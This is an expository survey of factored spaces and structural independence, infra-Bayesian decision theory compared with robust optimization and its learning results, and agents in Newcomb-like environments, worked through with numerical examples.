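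Factored spaces also cannot perfectly represent every distribution. Suppose someone encrypts a message by flipping some of its bits according to a random key, whose bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The message is statistically independent of the key and of the encrypted text, but not of the two together. Structural independence cannot reproduce this pattern, because if the history of the message overlaps with neither of the other two histories, it does not overlap with their union. So no factored space or graph fits this distribution perfectly.

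### Why histories capture independence

The main theorem in the 2024 paper extends the classical theorem from nodes to arbitrary variables. X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if they are conditionally independent given Z in every distribution that factorizes over Ω.

It is enough to prove this for events A, B and C, where A and B are independent given C if

P(A and C) × P(B and C) = P(A and B and C) × P(C).

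One direction has a short proof. Suppose the histories of A and B given C do not overlap, and let J be the history of A. Because C is a product, it constrains the factors in J and the remaining factors separately. A further constrains only the factors in J, and B further constrains only the rest. Let c and c′ be the probabilities that J and the rest, respectively, satisfy the constraints of C. Let a be the probability that J satisfies those of both C and A, and b the probability that the rest satisfy those of both C and B. The left side of the equation is then ac′ × cb and the right side is ab × cc′, which are equal.

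The other direction is harder to prove. A factor is relevant to A given C if changing the probabilities within that factor alone can change P(A | C). For example, when two fair coins agree, the first shows heads with probability ½. If the second coin instead lands heads 90 per cent of the time, this probability rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, so the second coin is relevant to the first, given that they agree. The proof has three steps.

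1. Assume that A and B are independent given C in every factorizing distribution. Take two such distributions, P and Q, that differ in only one factor and give C a positive probability. Their average also factorizes, so A and B are independent given C under P, Q and the average. Combining the three equations gives (P(A | C) − Q(A | C)) × (Q(B | C) − P(B | C)) = 0. Switching from P to Q therefore leaves the probability of A or the probability of B unchanged.

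2. Suppose the factor is relevant to A. Then some pair P and Q gives A different probabilities, and so do all pairs close to it. By the first step, none of these pairs changes the probability of B. On a path from these pairs to any other pair, the change in B's probability is zero exactly when a certain polynomial is zero. This polynomial is zero at infinitely many points, so it is zero everywhere. The factor is therefore irrelevant to B.

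3. The history of an event given C consists of exactly the factors that are relevant to it. This is the most technical part of the proof. Together with the second step, it means that no factor can be in both histories.

The same fact about polynomials gives the stronger result that X and Y are structurally independent given Z if they are independent given Z throughout even one small region of factorizing distributions. An independence that is not structural, like the one between a fair coin flip and whether it matches a second fair flip, therefore disappears under some arbitrarily small change in the probabilities.

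Garrabrant proved the 2024 paper's main theorem in 2021 under the name "fundamental theorem of finite factored sets". He wrote the probability of each event as a polynomial in the probabilities of the factors' values and showed that conditional independence corresponds to divisibility between such polynomials. The 2024 paper credits him with the first proof and its coauthor Mayer with the newer one. The two papers therefore give different proofs of the same theorem and should not count as independent discoveries of it.

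### Interventions and counterfactuals

Pearl's theory also covers interventions. He writes do(Y = y) for forcing Y to take the value y, which removes the arrows into Y and leaves everything else unchanged. Garrabrant and colleagues do not define such an operator or mention interventions in their three preservation results.

After a causal graph is mapped to a factored space, one can still define Pearl's operator by setting all of a node's factors to the value being forced. This gives the same probabilities as the operator does on the original graph. For example, making the sidewalk wet with a hose means setting both sidewalk factors to "yes". The probability of rain stays at 0.3, because the rain factor is independent of the other two. Seeing that the sidewalk is wet, by contrast, raises the probability of rain to 0.27 / 0.41, or about 66 per cent.

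This definition does not extend to every variable on a factored space. Suppose two coins both show tails and someone wants to force the share of heads to be ½. They could turn over either coin, and the factored space does not determine which. If a third variable depends on the first coin alone, the choice affects its value.

A factored space built from a Bayes net can give more precise answers to counterfactual questions than the net justifies. Suppose it rained and the sidewalk got wet. In the factored space, the probability that it would have been wet without the rain is 20 per cent, because the two sidewalk factors are independent. The Bayes net does not justify this independence, since nobody ever sees the same sidewalk both with and without rain on the same occasion. The net fixes only the probability of a wet sidewalk with rain, 0.9, and without rain, 0.2. The probability that the sidewalk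 would be wet in both cases can then be anything from 0.1 to 0.2, so the counterfactual probability can be anything from 11 to 22 per cent.

Someone who needs counterfactuals can merge the two sidewalk factors into a single factor with four values: never wet, wet only with rain, wet only without rain, and always wet. Ω still has eight points and the nodes keep the same structural independences, but whether the sidewalk would be wet with rain may now be correlated with whether it would be wet without rain. This corresponds to Pearl's structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its parents and its own noise term.

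### Infinite spaces

The theorem in the 2024 paper requires finitely many factors, each with finitely many values. This excludes most of the examples that motivate it, such as the temperature of a gas, unless one rounds every quantity. In 2021 Garrabrant left infinite factored sets for later, partly because many definitions extend to the infinite case in more than one way.

Mayer extends the theorem to any number of factors and to continuous variables. The main difficulty is conditioning on a continuous Z, because each value of Z usually has probability zero and a history can't be defined separately for each one. Mayer instead defines all these histories at once, as a set of factors that varies with the outcome, and ignores differences that have probability zero. X and Y are then structurally independent given Z if their histories are disjoint with probability 1. The theorem quantifies over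 distributions that keep the factors independent and assign probability zero to the same events as a given reference distribution.

With finitely many outcomes, one can check the product condition separately for each value of Z. Mayer gives a counterexample showing that this test does not work in general.

Mayer also applies structural independence to structural causal models and uses it to find the direction of a causal effect, though only in what he calls a toy setting. Standard methods for finding causes in data test for independences between the variables given in the data. He wants to also use independences between functions of those variables, and he describes his own work and the two earlier papers as first steps.

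### From factored spaces back to graphs

Because the embedding is strict, it has no inverse that covers every factored space. In *From Finite Factors to Bayes Nets*, Bostock investigated how much of an inverse is possible. He drew the histories of three variables as overlapping circles and asked which Bayes net each drawing corresponds to.

Factors that belong to only one history don't affect the independences, so Bostock ignored them. That leaves three regions shared by exactly two histories and one shared by all three. Each of these four regions either contains a factor or does not, which gives 16 drawings. He had hoped to match every drawing with one Bayes net, or one class of equivalent nets, but some drawings fit several. For example, suppose the three variables are the same temperature in Fahrenheit, Celsius and kelvin. Conditioning on any one reading makes the other two independent,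 so three different chains fit, each with a different reading in the middle.

Bostock therefore matched each drawing with the set of all Bayes nets that a single distribution satisfies. He found 15 such sets. Two drawings share a set because, when each pair of variables shares a factor that the third lacks, adding a factor shared by all three does not change the set.

A commenter objected to one of the rules behind this result, which says that any distribution that fits the graph A → B ← C also fits a chain with B in the middle. The rule fails when A and C are two independent coin flips and B records whether they agree. These variables fit A → B ← C, but the chain requires the coins to be independent given B, and they are not. Bostock replied that he had assumed no loss of information, and that this condition was much stronger than he had realized. It requires each variable to determine the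 value of every factor in its history. A variable that records only whether two coins agree doesn't meet this condition, and neither does the mean of a list.

Under this condition, the count of 15 is correct. Each variable is then a bundle of factors, and two bundles are independent given a third exactly when the third contains every factor they share. Applying this rule to the 16 drawings gives 15 different patterns of independence. But the condition also excludes the variables for which factored spaces improve on graphs. Bostock conjectured, but did not prove, that the correspondence holds for any number of variables. For four variables, he first estimated 1,617 drawings and later 1,577.

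### Inferring time from data

Pearl's method can sometimes infer the direction of causation from observations alone. Garrabrant objects that somebody first has to supply the variables, and these could be the wrong ones, as when a doctor has misidentified a symptom. Garrabrant's approach starts with a set of outcomes and their probabilities, and any function of the outcome can be a variable.

The simplest example in his 2021 paper has only two bits. Suppose one is the bit somebody sent and the other is the bit that arrived, with these probabilities.

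| | Received 1 | Received 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent 1 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Sent 0 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

From these two variables alone, Pearl's method cannot determine which came first, because an arrow in either direction fits the table. But the table also defines a third variable, whether the bit flipped on the way. A flip has probability 0.14 / 0.7 = 0.2 if the sender sent 1 and 0.06 / 0.3 = 0.2 if the sender sent 0. The flip is therefore independent of the sent bit, but not of the received bit.

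Assume this independence is structural, so the histories of the sent bit and the flip do not overlap. The received bit and the flip together determine the sent bit, so every factor in the sent bit's history is in the history of the received bit or of the flip. None of these factors is in the flip's history, so they are all in the received bit's history. By the same argument, the received bit's history also contains the flip's history. The flip is uncertain, so its history is not empty, and the received bit's history therefore contains at least one factor that the sent bit's history does not. The sent bit is therefore strictly before the received bit in every factored space that fits.

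Pearl's method also assumes that the independences in the data are structural. The table could come from a process in which the received bit causes the sent one, but then the sent bit would be independent of the flip only by coincidence. The inference fails if the sent bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, because the received bit is then independent of the flip as well. The argument would then put each bit strictly before the other, so at least one of the independences has to be a coincidence, and the data do not show which.

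Shah describes a similar example and attributes the advantage over Pearl's method to one variable being a function of the other two. In this example, though, Pearl's method would reach the same order if someone gave it the flip as a third variable, because the sent bit and the flip are independent and both are related to the received bit, which is the pattern of a collider. The advantage is that nobody had to think of the flip beforehand. Giving Pearl's method every variable that can be defined on the outcomes would not provide the same advantage because, as Garrabrant argues, many of these variables are functions of one another, and the method cannot handle that.

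Garrabrant concedes that Pearl's method can sometimes infer an order in time that his own cannot. He attributes this to Pearl's additional assumption that the given variables are the right ones. When that assumption is justified, as in an experiment designed to measure particular quantities, it is useful information that his approach leaves out.

Searching for a factored space that fits could also take a lot of computation. A set of four outcomes has four factorizations, but a set of 16, enough for four bits, has about 182 billion. The right factored space may also have more points than there are outcomes, as the one for rain and the sidewalk does. The 2021 paper has two small examples of inferring time, with two and three bits, but no general procedure for larger ones.

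## Comparing infra-Bayesian decisions with robust optimization

Agents often don't know exact probabilities. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that know only some facts about the probabilities. An infra-Bayesian agent judges each choice by its worst case. Engineers do the same in robust optimization, where they look for the decision that does best under the least favourable values of the unknown quantities.

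Infra-Bayesianism and robust optimization use the same rule for choosing and differ mainly in how an agent updates its beliefs after new information. People who compare the two often confuse this update with how the agent represents its beliefs and how it chooses.

### Ranges of probabilities

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions that together represent one belief. "Convex" means the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means it contains their limits. For a single event, such as rain tomorrow, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.8. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, credit Isaac Levi with the name and Peter Walley with the general theory of imprecise probability built around such sets.

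In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained why an agent might want a set of distributions as its hypothesis. Suppose the agent watches an endless sequence of bits and suspects that every second bit is 0. It has no idea about the others, which may follow a rule too complex for it to compute. Its hypothesis can be the set of all distributions that make every second bit 0, whatever they imply about the rest. A Bayesian agent would average these distributions into one, which makes definite predictions about the other bits too. Any distribution that the agent can compute with has limited complexity, so a Bayesian agent is in effect certain that the whole world has limited complexity. Learning theorists use the term non-realizability for situations in which none of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly.

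### The rule for choosing

Suppose a safe action yields a reward of 0.4, and a risky one yields 1 with an unknown probability between 0.3 and 0.8, and 0 otherwise. The maximin rule picks the action with the highest minimum expected reward over the credal set. That minimum is 0.4 for the safe action and 0.3 for the risky one, so the agent chooses the safe action.

Robust optimization solves

max over actions a of min over p of (expected payoff of a under p),

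which is the same formula, so it picks the same action. An agent that treats all values of p as equally likely uses their average instead. The risky action is then worth 0.55, and the agent takes the risk.

The uncertainty set in robust optimization does not have to be convex to match a credal set. If an engineer allows only the values 0.3 and 0.8, the matching credal set also contains everything in between. The worst case stays at 0.3 because the expected payoff changes linearly as one distribution is mixed with another, so it reaches its minimum at a corner of the set. The two descriptions are therefore equivalent in the sense that they give every action the same worst-case value.

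Economists call the rule maxmin expected utility. As Kosoy and Pathak note, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that it follows from natural axioms about preferences. Walley calls a gamble's lowest expected payoff its lower prevision, which is the highest price a cautious buyer would pay for the gamble. For the risky action, that price is 0.3.

A translator has to check whether the worst case is chosen before or after the agent randomizes. Suppose one bet pays 1 if it rains and another pays 1 if it does not, and the probability of rain lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Each bet guarantees an expected payoff of 0.3. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them guarantees 0.5, because the coin picks the winning bet half the time whether or not it rains. But this works only if the worst-case probability is fixed before the coin lands. An adversary who picks it afterwards can reduce the expected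 payoff to 0.3.

An infra-Bayesian agent can also have several hypotheses, each with its own credal set. Suppose one forecaster puts p between 0.3 and 0.8, and another between 0.6 and 0.9. If the agent gives each forecaster a weight of ½, the risky action scores ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.45, which beats the safe action's 0.4. If it has no basis for weights, it considers every value of p that either forecaster allows, and the risky action scores 0.3. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, call the first combination a classical mixture and the second a Knightian one. Uncertainty is Knightian when the agent has no grounds for assigning probabilities.

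### How ordinary updating reverses a choice

An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the agent can bet on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow". A winning bet pays 1.

The first bet wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportion of black to yellow balls. The second wins with probability 1/3 if all 60 balls are black, and more often otherwise. The agent therefore bets on "black or yellow", which has the higher guaranteed probability of winning.

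Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow and may switch bets. The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in it. If the urn has no black balls, the ball must be red. If it has 60, the ball is black with probability 2/3. "Black or yellow" now wins only if the ball is black, so its guarantee falls to 0. "Red or yellow" wins only if the ball is red, so its guarantee is 1/3, and the agent switches to it.

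An agent that bets on "black or yellow" and switches on hearing "not yellow" wins if the ball is yellow or red but loses if it is black. Before the draw, that plan guarantees only 1/3, while keeping the original bet guarantees 2/3. The agent would even pay to switch, and a fee of 0.1 would lower the plan's guarantee to about 0.23.

This is called dynamic inconsistency, because the agent's later choices depart from the plan it judged best at the start. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy traced it to hedging. Before the news, the unknown proportion did not affect the first bet, because each ball that was yellow instead of black also won. Updating each distribution separately discards the yellow branch and so removes the hedge.

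### The added constant

Infra-Bayesianism keeps a record of the discarded branch. Aryal and colleagues define its basic object, an a-measure, as a pair (λμ, b). The first part is a probability distribution μ multiplied by a scale factor λ, and b is a constant; neither λ nor b may be negative. The pair gives a payoff function f the value

λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b.

For finite problems, an infradistribution is a set of such pairs, and it assigns f the lowest value that any pair gives. A credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

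After news, the agent changes each pair as follows.

1. It deletes the probability of all outcomes that the news rules out, without scaling up what remains.

2. It adds to the constant the expected payoff that the deleted outcomes would have brought.

3. When it has done this for every pair, it shifts and rescales the whole set so that a payoff of 0 in every remaining case has value 0, and a payoff of 1 in every remaining case has value 1.

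In the urn example, both bets would have paid 1 on yellow, so the constant grows by the probability of yellow. The table shows the result for three possible urns.

| Black balls in the urn | Weight on red | Weight on black | Constant | Value of staying with "black or yellow" | Value of switching to "red or yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
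| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The lowest values are 2/3 for staying and 1/3 for switching, the same as before the draw, so the agent stays. The third step changes nothing here because a payoff of 0 is already worth 0 in the last row and a payoff of 1 is worth 1 in every row.

If the agent has only one distribution, the update gives the same answer as Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent knows that the urn has 30 black and 30 yellow balls, so only the middle row applies. A payoff of 0 is worth 1/3 and a payoff of 1 is worth 1, so the third step subtracts 1/3 and divides by 2/3. Both bets go from 2/3 to 1/2, which is the ordinary probability of black, or of red, given that the ball is not yellow.

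### What the update needs and what it adds

The infra-Bayesian update needs more information than Bayes' rule. The agent has to know what utility it would have received in the branches that did not happen, and therefore what it would have done there. Kosoy told Filan that the update depends on both the agent's utility function and its policy in those branches.

As a result, the same news can lead to different beliefs. In the table, the urn with 60 black balls is the worst case for every bet on the remaining colours, so the agent acts as if black had probability 2/3. If the agent is instead choosing between a bet on black alone and a bet on red alone, both of which pay nothing on yellow, the constants are 0. The worst urn for the bet on black then has no black balls, so the agent bets on red. Inferring an agent's opinion about the urn from its updated infradistribution therefore requires knowing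 the stakes as well.

The updated belief in the table amounts to a single distribution, which a credal set could represent, but other stakes produce beliefs that no credal set can represent. Suppose yellow would have paid ½ and the agent, having heard "not yellow", considers bets on black with different prizes. After rescaling, a prize of ¼ is worth ¼ and a prize of ½ is worth ½, but a prize of 1 is also worth only ½. For the largest prize, the worst urn is the one without black balls, where a bigger prize never pays out. Under a credal set, doubling a prize always doubles its worst-case value. The embedding of credal sets in infradistributions is therefore strict.

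An agent can choose well without this larger class, however. Kosoy pointed out in the interview that it can keep its credal set, choose its whole policy in advance by the maximin rule, and follow that policy without updating. In the urn example, it would compare "stay after 'not yellow'" with "switch after 'not yellow'" before the draw and choose to stay. An infra-Bayesian agent that starts from a credal set thus reduces to a single robust optimization over policies. The reduction preserves the worst-case value of every policy, but the agent must plan for every possible observation before making any. With the constants, an agent can plan as it goes and still keep to the policy that was best at the start.

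### Robust Markov decision processes

Robust optimization has its own models of repeated choice. In a robust MDP, an adversary picks each transition distribution from an allowed set. In the pump example, running a working pump broke it with probability 0.1. Suppose the operator knows only that this probability lies between 0.05 and 0.2 and may change from day to day. The repairing policy is worth less from a broken pump than from a working one, so the adversary always picks 0.2. The guaranteed value V then satisfies

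V = 1 + 0.9 × [0.8V + 0.2 × (−2 + 0.9V)],

which gives V ≈ 5.42 instead of 7.52. No policy guarantees more.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, note that a robust MDP is equivalent to a zero-sum stochastic game, in which two players with opposite interests move a system from state to state. One player chooses the action, and the other chooses the distribution from the allowed set. In the pump example, the operator plays against someone who sets the breakage probability each day.

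This equivalence preserves the guaranteed value of every policy but not necessarily what the players see. Appel and Kosoy cite an algorithm by Qiaomin Xie and colleagues that learns zero-sum games in polynomial time, with regret that grows like the square root of the number of episodes. The algorithm requires the learner to observe the opponent's actions. The operator sees whether the pump broke but not the probability that the adversary chose, so the algorithm cannot be used here unchanged.

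The order of moves matters here too. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) considers games in which both players move at the same time and the agent does not know the payoffs. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not. If the agent's only options are heads and tails, and each has a credal set covering both of the opponent's moves, then both have a worst case of −1. Kosoy instead makes every randomized strategy an option, so the agent can show each side half the time and guarantee an expected payoff of 0, the value of the game.

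### Learning which robust model is true

So far the agent has known the allowed set, but Appel and Kosoy study an agent that has to learn it. They start with a class of models, each of which assigns a credal set over outcomes to every action. In each round, the agent picks an action, an adversary picks a distribution from the true model's set for that action, and the agent sees the outcome and its reward. The adversary may react to everything that has happened so far.

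One example is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well. People are harder to predict and may change their behaviour because of what the robot did yesterday, so a model may only narrow down what they might do.

Appel and Kosoy measure performance by regret against the maximin value, which for a model M and T rounds is

T × (the highest worst-case expected reward of any action under M) − (the agent's expected total reward).

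The worst case of this difference is taken over all environments consistent with M. In the example with the safe and the risky action, the maximin value is 0.4 per round, so an agent should earn a total reward of at least about 400 in 1,000 rounds.

Under this benchmark, the agent's caution depends on how informative its true hypotheses are. If the risky action in fact pays 80 per cent of the time, an agent that always plays safe has no regret but misses out on 400. Suppose the class also contains a model on which the risky action pays with probability at least 0.7. That model is also true, so an agent with low regret against every model in the class has to earn about 700.

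Adversarial reinforcement learning usually compares the agent with the best policy in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy reject that benchmark because Yi Tian and colleagues found robust MDPs for which regret against it must grow exponentially with episode length.

The approach borrows the idea of an adversary who chooses each transition from an allowed set from the robust MDP literature. Most work on reinforcement learning with robust MDPs assumes that each allowed set is a ball, meaning all distributions within some distance of a central one, and that the agent trains in the MDP made up of these centres. These assumptions describe an engineer who trains a robot in a fairly accurate simulator and wants it to cope with the differences outside. Appel and Kosoy drop both assumptions. Their agent has no simulator and learns from the real environment while the adversary is acting. They identify one earlier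 paper with such an agent, by Shiau Hong Lim and colleagues in 2013, but there each allowed set was either a single distribution or a set that the agent already knew.

The algorithm makes its forecasts with a kind of betting market. Each model has a bettor who profits reliably if the model is true and the market's forecasts lie far outside its credal sets. The algorithm sets the odds to keep the bettors' total wealth constant. No bettor can keep winning, because its wealth would eventually exceed the total, so the forecasts must on the whole stay close to the credal sets of any true model.

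A forecast can stay close to a credal set and still overestimate an action's reward. Suppose a true model sets a lower bound of 0.7 on the reward for an action, and the actual reward is always 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is fully consistent with the model but too high. The market therefore includes a pessimistic trader that profits whenever the forecasts exceed the reward the agent gets. If the model gave a single exact distribution for each action, accurate forecasts could not be too optimistic in this way.

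Given a forecast and the models that the data have not ruled out, the algorithm chooses a probability distribution over actions that keeps regret low under the models it cannot yet distinguish from the forecast. Under the other models, its actions produce evidence against the forecast.

For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of length H, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret of order H√(S³AT) is achievable, up to logarithmic factors. Tian and colleagues' earlier bound was of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3). If the number of episodes grows a hundredfold, the new bound grows by a factor of 10 and the old one by a factor of about 22.

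The improvement in H comes mostly from an extra assumption. Appel and Kosoy consider only robust MDPs in which the adversary could keep the expected reward for the rest of an episode at 1 or less. Tian and colleagues did not assume this, which accounts for one factor of H in their bound. If we remove that factor and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A. With ten states and four actions, that is 40 million episodes. The better growth in T is a theoretical advance, but an engineer with a moderate amount of data could not assume that the new bound is tighter.

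Appel and Kosoy also improve on the results of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options, called arms, in which the agent learns only from the arms it tries. Kosoy had shown that an agent can achieve regret of order √T for a large class of bandits with credal sets, in which linear constraints define each hypothesis. Her bound grew with the square of the number of dimensions needed to describe a hypothesis, while the 2025 bound grows in proportion to that number.

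### What an efficient learner can do

All these results concern how much data an agent needs. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for robust MDPs is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T in this setting.

Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm for a narrower bandit problem, with regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors. Arms are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, and the reward is linear. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. For example, under one hypothesis the two coordinates of the outcome might add up, on average, to a number set by the arm, while the adversary chooses how to split it. A further condition rules out equations whose solutions only just touch the ball of outcomes.

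The learner keeps a region of pairs of arm and average outcome that it regards as possible. It starts with a small region, plays the arm with the best worst case inside it, and enlarges the region when the observed average falls outside. Because the region leaves out outcomes that the learner has not yet seen, its estimates tend to be optimistic, which makes it try promising arms. In a simpler version, it plays each arm for a fixed number of rounds, and regret over T rounds grows like T^(2/3). To reach √T, it has to stop playing the current arm as soon as the outcomes stray too far from the region. Kosoy and Pathak report that the AI model GPT-6 Astra made this improvement after they gave it their notes.

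Small changes make the problem NP-hard:

- replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite set
- replacing the ball of arms with a general polytope, a shape with flat faces
- allowing constraints of a slightly more complex form.

In each of these cases, the robust optimization problem is already hard. Even an agent that knows the true hypothesis cannot efficiently find the arm with the best worst case, unless P = NP. Kosoy and Pathak prove that a learner could be used to solve this planning problem, so learning is hard too. They also give an example where planning is easy but learning is still hard.

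Kosoy and Pathak reuse existing results by relating their problem to two older ones. Ordinary linear bandits, in which each arm has a fixed average reward, are a special case of their problem, so the known lower bound of order √T applies and no learner can do substantially better. If there are only finitely many arms, Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, already works. It earns nearly as much as the best single arm would have in hindsight, which is at least the guaranteed value of the arm with the best worst case.

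### Whether it is an old theory under a new name

Much of the evidence that infra-Bayesianism is an existing form of robust decision theory comes from its founders. Kosoy told Filan that it builds on imprecise probability, which mathematical economists already used, though she had only vaguely heard of the idea when she started. The maximin rule is Gilboa and Schmeidler's, and the simplest infradistributions are Levi's credal sets. The terminology has also moved closer to the older literature, with Kosoy's "imprecise bandits" of 2024 becoming "robust bandits" in the 2025 paper.

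Kosoy said in the interview that the main novelty is connecting imprecise probability to reinforcement learning theory, and that she and Appel had also generalized imprecise probability. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, a short entry in a mathematics wiki, likewise says that infradistributions generalize credal sets, which in turn generalize probability distributions. The bet on black with a prize of 1 supports her claim of generalization, because no credal set gives it the same value as a prize of ½ after the news.

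But the learning results do not use this generalization. The beliefs in the 2025 and 2026 papers are plain credal sets, without constants. When Appel and Kosoy apply their theory to robust MDPs, the agent picks a complete policy at the start of each episode, so it never has to update during an episode. These theorems do not depend on the infra-Bayesian update, and someone who knows robust decision theory can read them as new results in that field.

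The update also has a partial precedent. In 1993, Gilboa and Schmeidler studied rules that compare options after an event by holding fixed what would have happened if the event had not occurred. Kosoy and Appel added an object that stores the result, so an agent can update repeatedly without returning to its original credal set.

Infra-Bayesianism can therefore be accurately called robust decision theory in claims about a single choice or the regret bounds, but not in claims about beliefs after an update. Aryal and colleagues point to another difference from robust MDPs, which usually assume that the environment does not depend on the agent's policy. Kosoy and Appel also wanted to cover environments that do, such as Newcomb's problem, in which someone fills a box with money according to a prediction of the agent's choice.

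## Translating beliefs about worlds that react to the agent's policy

In Newcomb's problem, a person is offered a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already guessed what she will do. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and is empty otherwise.

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever the opaque box contains. But people who take only the opaque box tend to leave with $1,000,000, while those who take both tend to leave with $1,000. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Benford (2009) recalls in *What does Newcomb’s Paradox Teach us?* that Newcomb himself would take one box. Nozick found that almost everyone thinks the answer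 is obvious, but people split about evenly over what it is.

### What a Markov decision process leaves out

In an MDP, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action. If the state records whether the opaque box is full, the person's policy cannot affect the contents, so taking both boxes is always better. The maximin rule in a robust MDP also favours taking both, because if an adversary chooses the contents, taking only the opaque box guarantees nothing, while taking both guarantees $1,000.

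One workaround is to write Newcomb's problem as an MDP in which the action determines whether the box is filled. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), note that this works if the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy. With an accuracy of 99 per cent, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000. The MDP gives the correct averages, but it has the box filled after the choice instead of before it.

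The shortcut can fail when the agent randomizes and the predictor knows only the probabilities. In Death in Damascus, a person chooses to be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and Death goes to the city where he expects to find her. Surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. If she decides by tossing a fair coin that Death cannot foresee, she survives half the time, so her policy is worth 5. In an MDP where Death follows her action, every policy is worth 0. Newcomb's problem avoids this failure because its payoff is the sum of a part that depends on the prediction and a part that depends on the action, whereas in Death in Damascus the payoff depends on whether the prediction and the action match.

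Bell and colleagues therefore define a Newcomblike decision process, which is an MDP whose transitions and rewards may also depend on the agent's policy. Their motivating example is a self-driving car. In an experiment where the car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers do not know which day it is, careful driving may well perform better. But once such cars are common and everyone knows they are careful, people cut in front of them, and careful driving becomes slower and less safe than the experiment suggested. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) studies a related class of environments, which can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done.

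Standard learning methods can go wrong in such processes. Many estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner keeps trying every action and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it uses is optimal given that the agent follows the policy. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking one under any policy, so it is the only ratifiable choice, and the learner cannot settle on taking one box. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose by flipping a fair coin. A learner that always favours one action and only occasionally tries the other can never settle on that policy.

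### Four forms of a hypothesis

A Newcomblike decision process assumes a known rule for how the world reacts to the policy. Kosoy and Appel wanted an agent that could hold vague beliefs about such a world, and they worked out how to convert these beliefs between four forms. Below, a history is the complete sequence of actions and observations. Policies are deterministic, so a coin that the agent tosses must count as an observation.

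- A belief function gives an infradistribution over histories for each policy. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* introduced this form as a counterpart to an ordinary environment, which gives a probability distribution over histories for each policy.
- A state-by-state model with actions gives a belief about the starting state and, for each state and action, a belief about the next state and observation. This is the infra-Bayesian version of a POMDP.
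- A belief over complete worlds covers everything that happens, including what the agent does.
- A state-by-state model without actions gives a belief about the starting state and a rule for what follows each state. The agent's actions are among the things that follow.

Repeatedly applying the transition rule converts a state-by-state model into complete histories. To convert complete histories back into a state-by-state model, one puts the entire future in the hidden starting state and has each transition reveal one more step of it. All the uncertainty is then about the starting state.

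To turn a belief function into a belief over complete worlds, one combines its beliefs for all policies into a single set, without assigning probabilities to the policies. To recover the belief for a given policy, one keeps the worlds consistent with that policy and gives all others the best possible utility (1 if utilities run from 0 to 1, infinity if they have no upper limit). Because the agent judges by the worst case, those other worlds drop out of the comparison.

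Unlike the update after an observation, this step ignores the payoffs in the discarded branches, because an agent evaluating one policy does not need to know what other policies would have earned.

The conversion back to a belief function can fail if the belief over complete worlds assigns probabilities to the agent's own choice. Suppose an agent can leave a fuse box alone, which is worth 0.4, or cut the power, which is worth 0, and its belief is a single distribution on which it leaves the box alone with probability 0.999. When the conversion evaluates one choice, it replaces the probability of the other choice with an equal amount of guaranteed utility. Cutting the power therefore appears to be worth 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999, while leaving the box alone appears to be worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006. The agent cuts the power, the worse option, because its belief gave that choice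 such a low probability.

The remedy is a set of two distributions, one in which the agent certainly cuts the power and one in which it certainly does not. The worst cases are then 0 and 0.4, so the agent leaves the fuse box alone. In general, the set needs a distribution for each policy in which the agent follows that policy. Kosoy and Appel make this precise by requiring that converting a belief over complete worlds into a belief function and back returns the original belief.

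Under this condition, all routes between the four forms provably agree. There is a separate proof for each of three kinds of hypothesis, which differ in how much a complete world has to record.

### Causal hypotheses

An environment is a fixed rule that gives the next observation after any sequence of actions and observations that ends in an action. A hypothesis is causal if some belief over environments gives the same results as the hypothesis for every policy. For example, a machine has a tea button and a coffee button, and the labels may have been swapped, so there are two possible environments. Neither depends on what the customer would have pressed on another occasion.

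The belief over environments is not unique. Suppose a lamp turns red or green with equal probability whichever of two switches someone uses. This could be an equal mixture of "always red" and "always green", or of two environments in which the switch determines the colour, with the colours swapped between them. Both mixtures give the same results under every policy. Converting environments into a belief function and back therefore returns the largest belief that gives those results, which may not be the original one.

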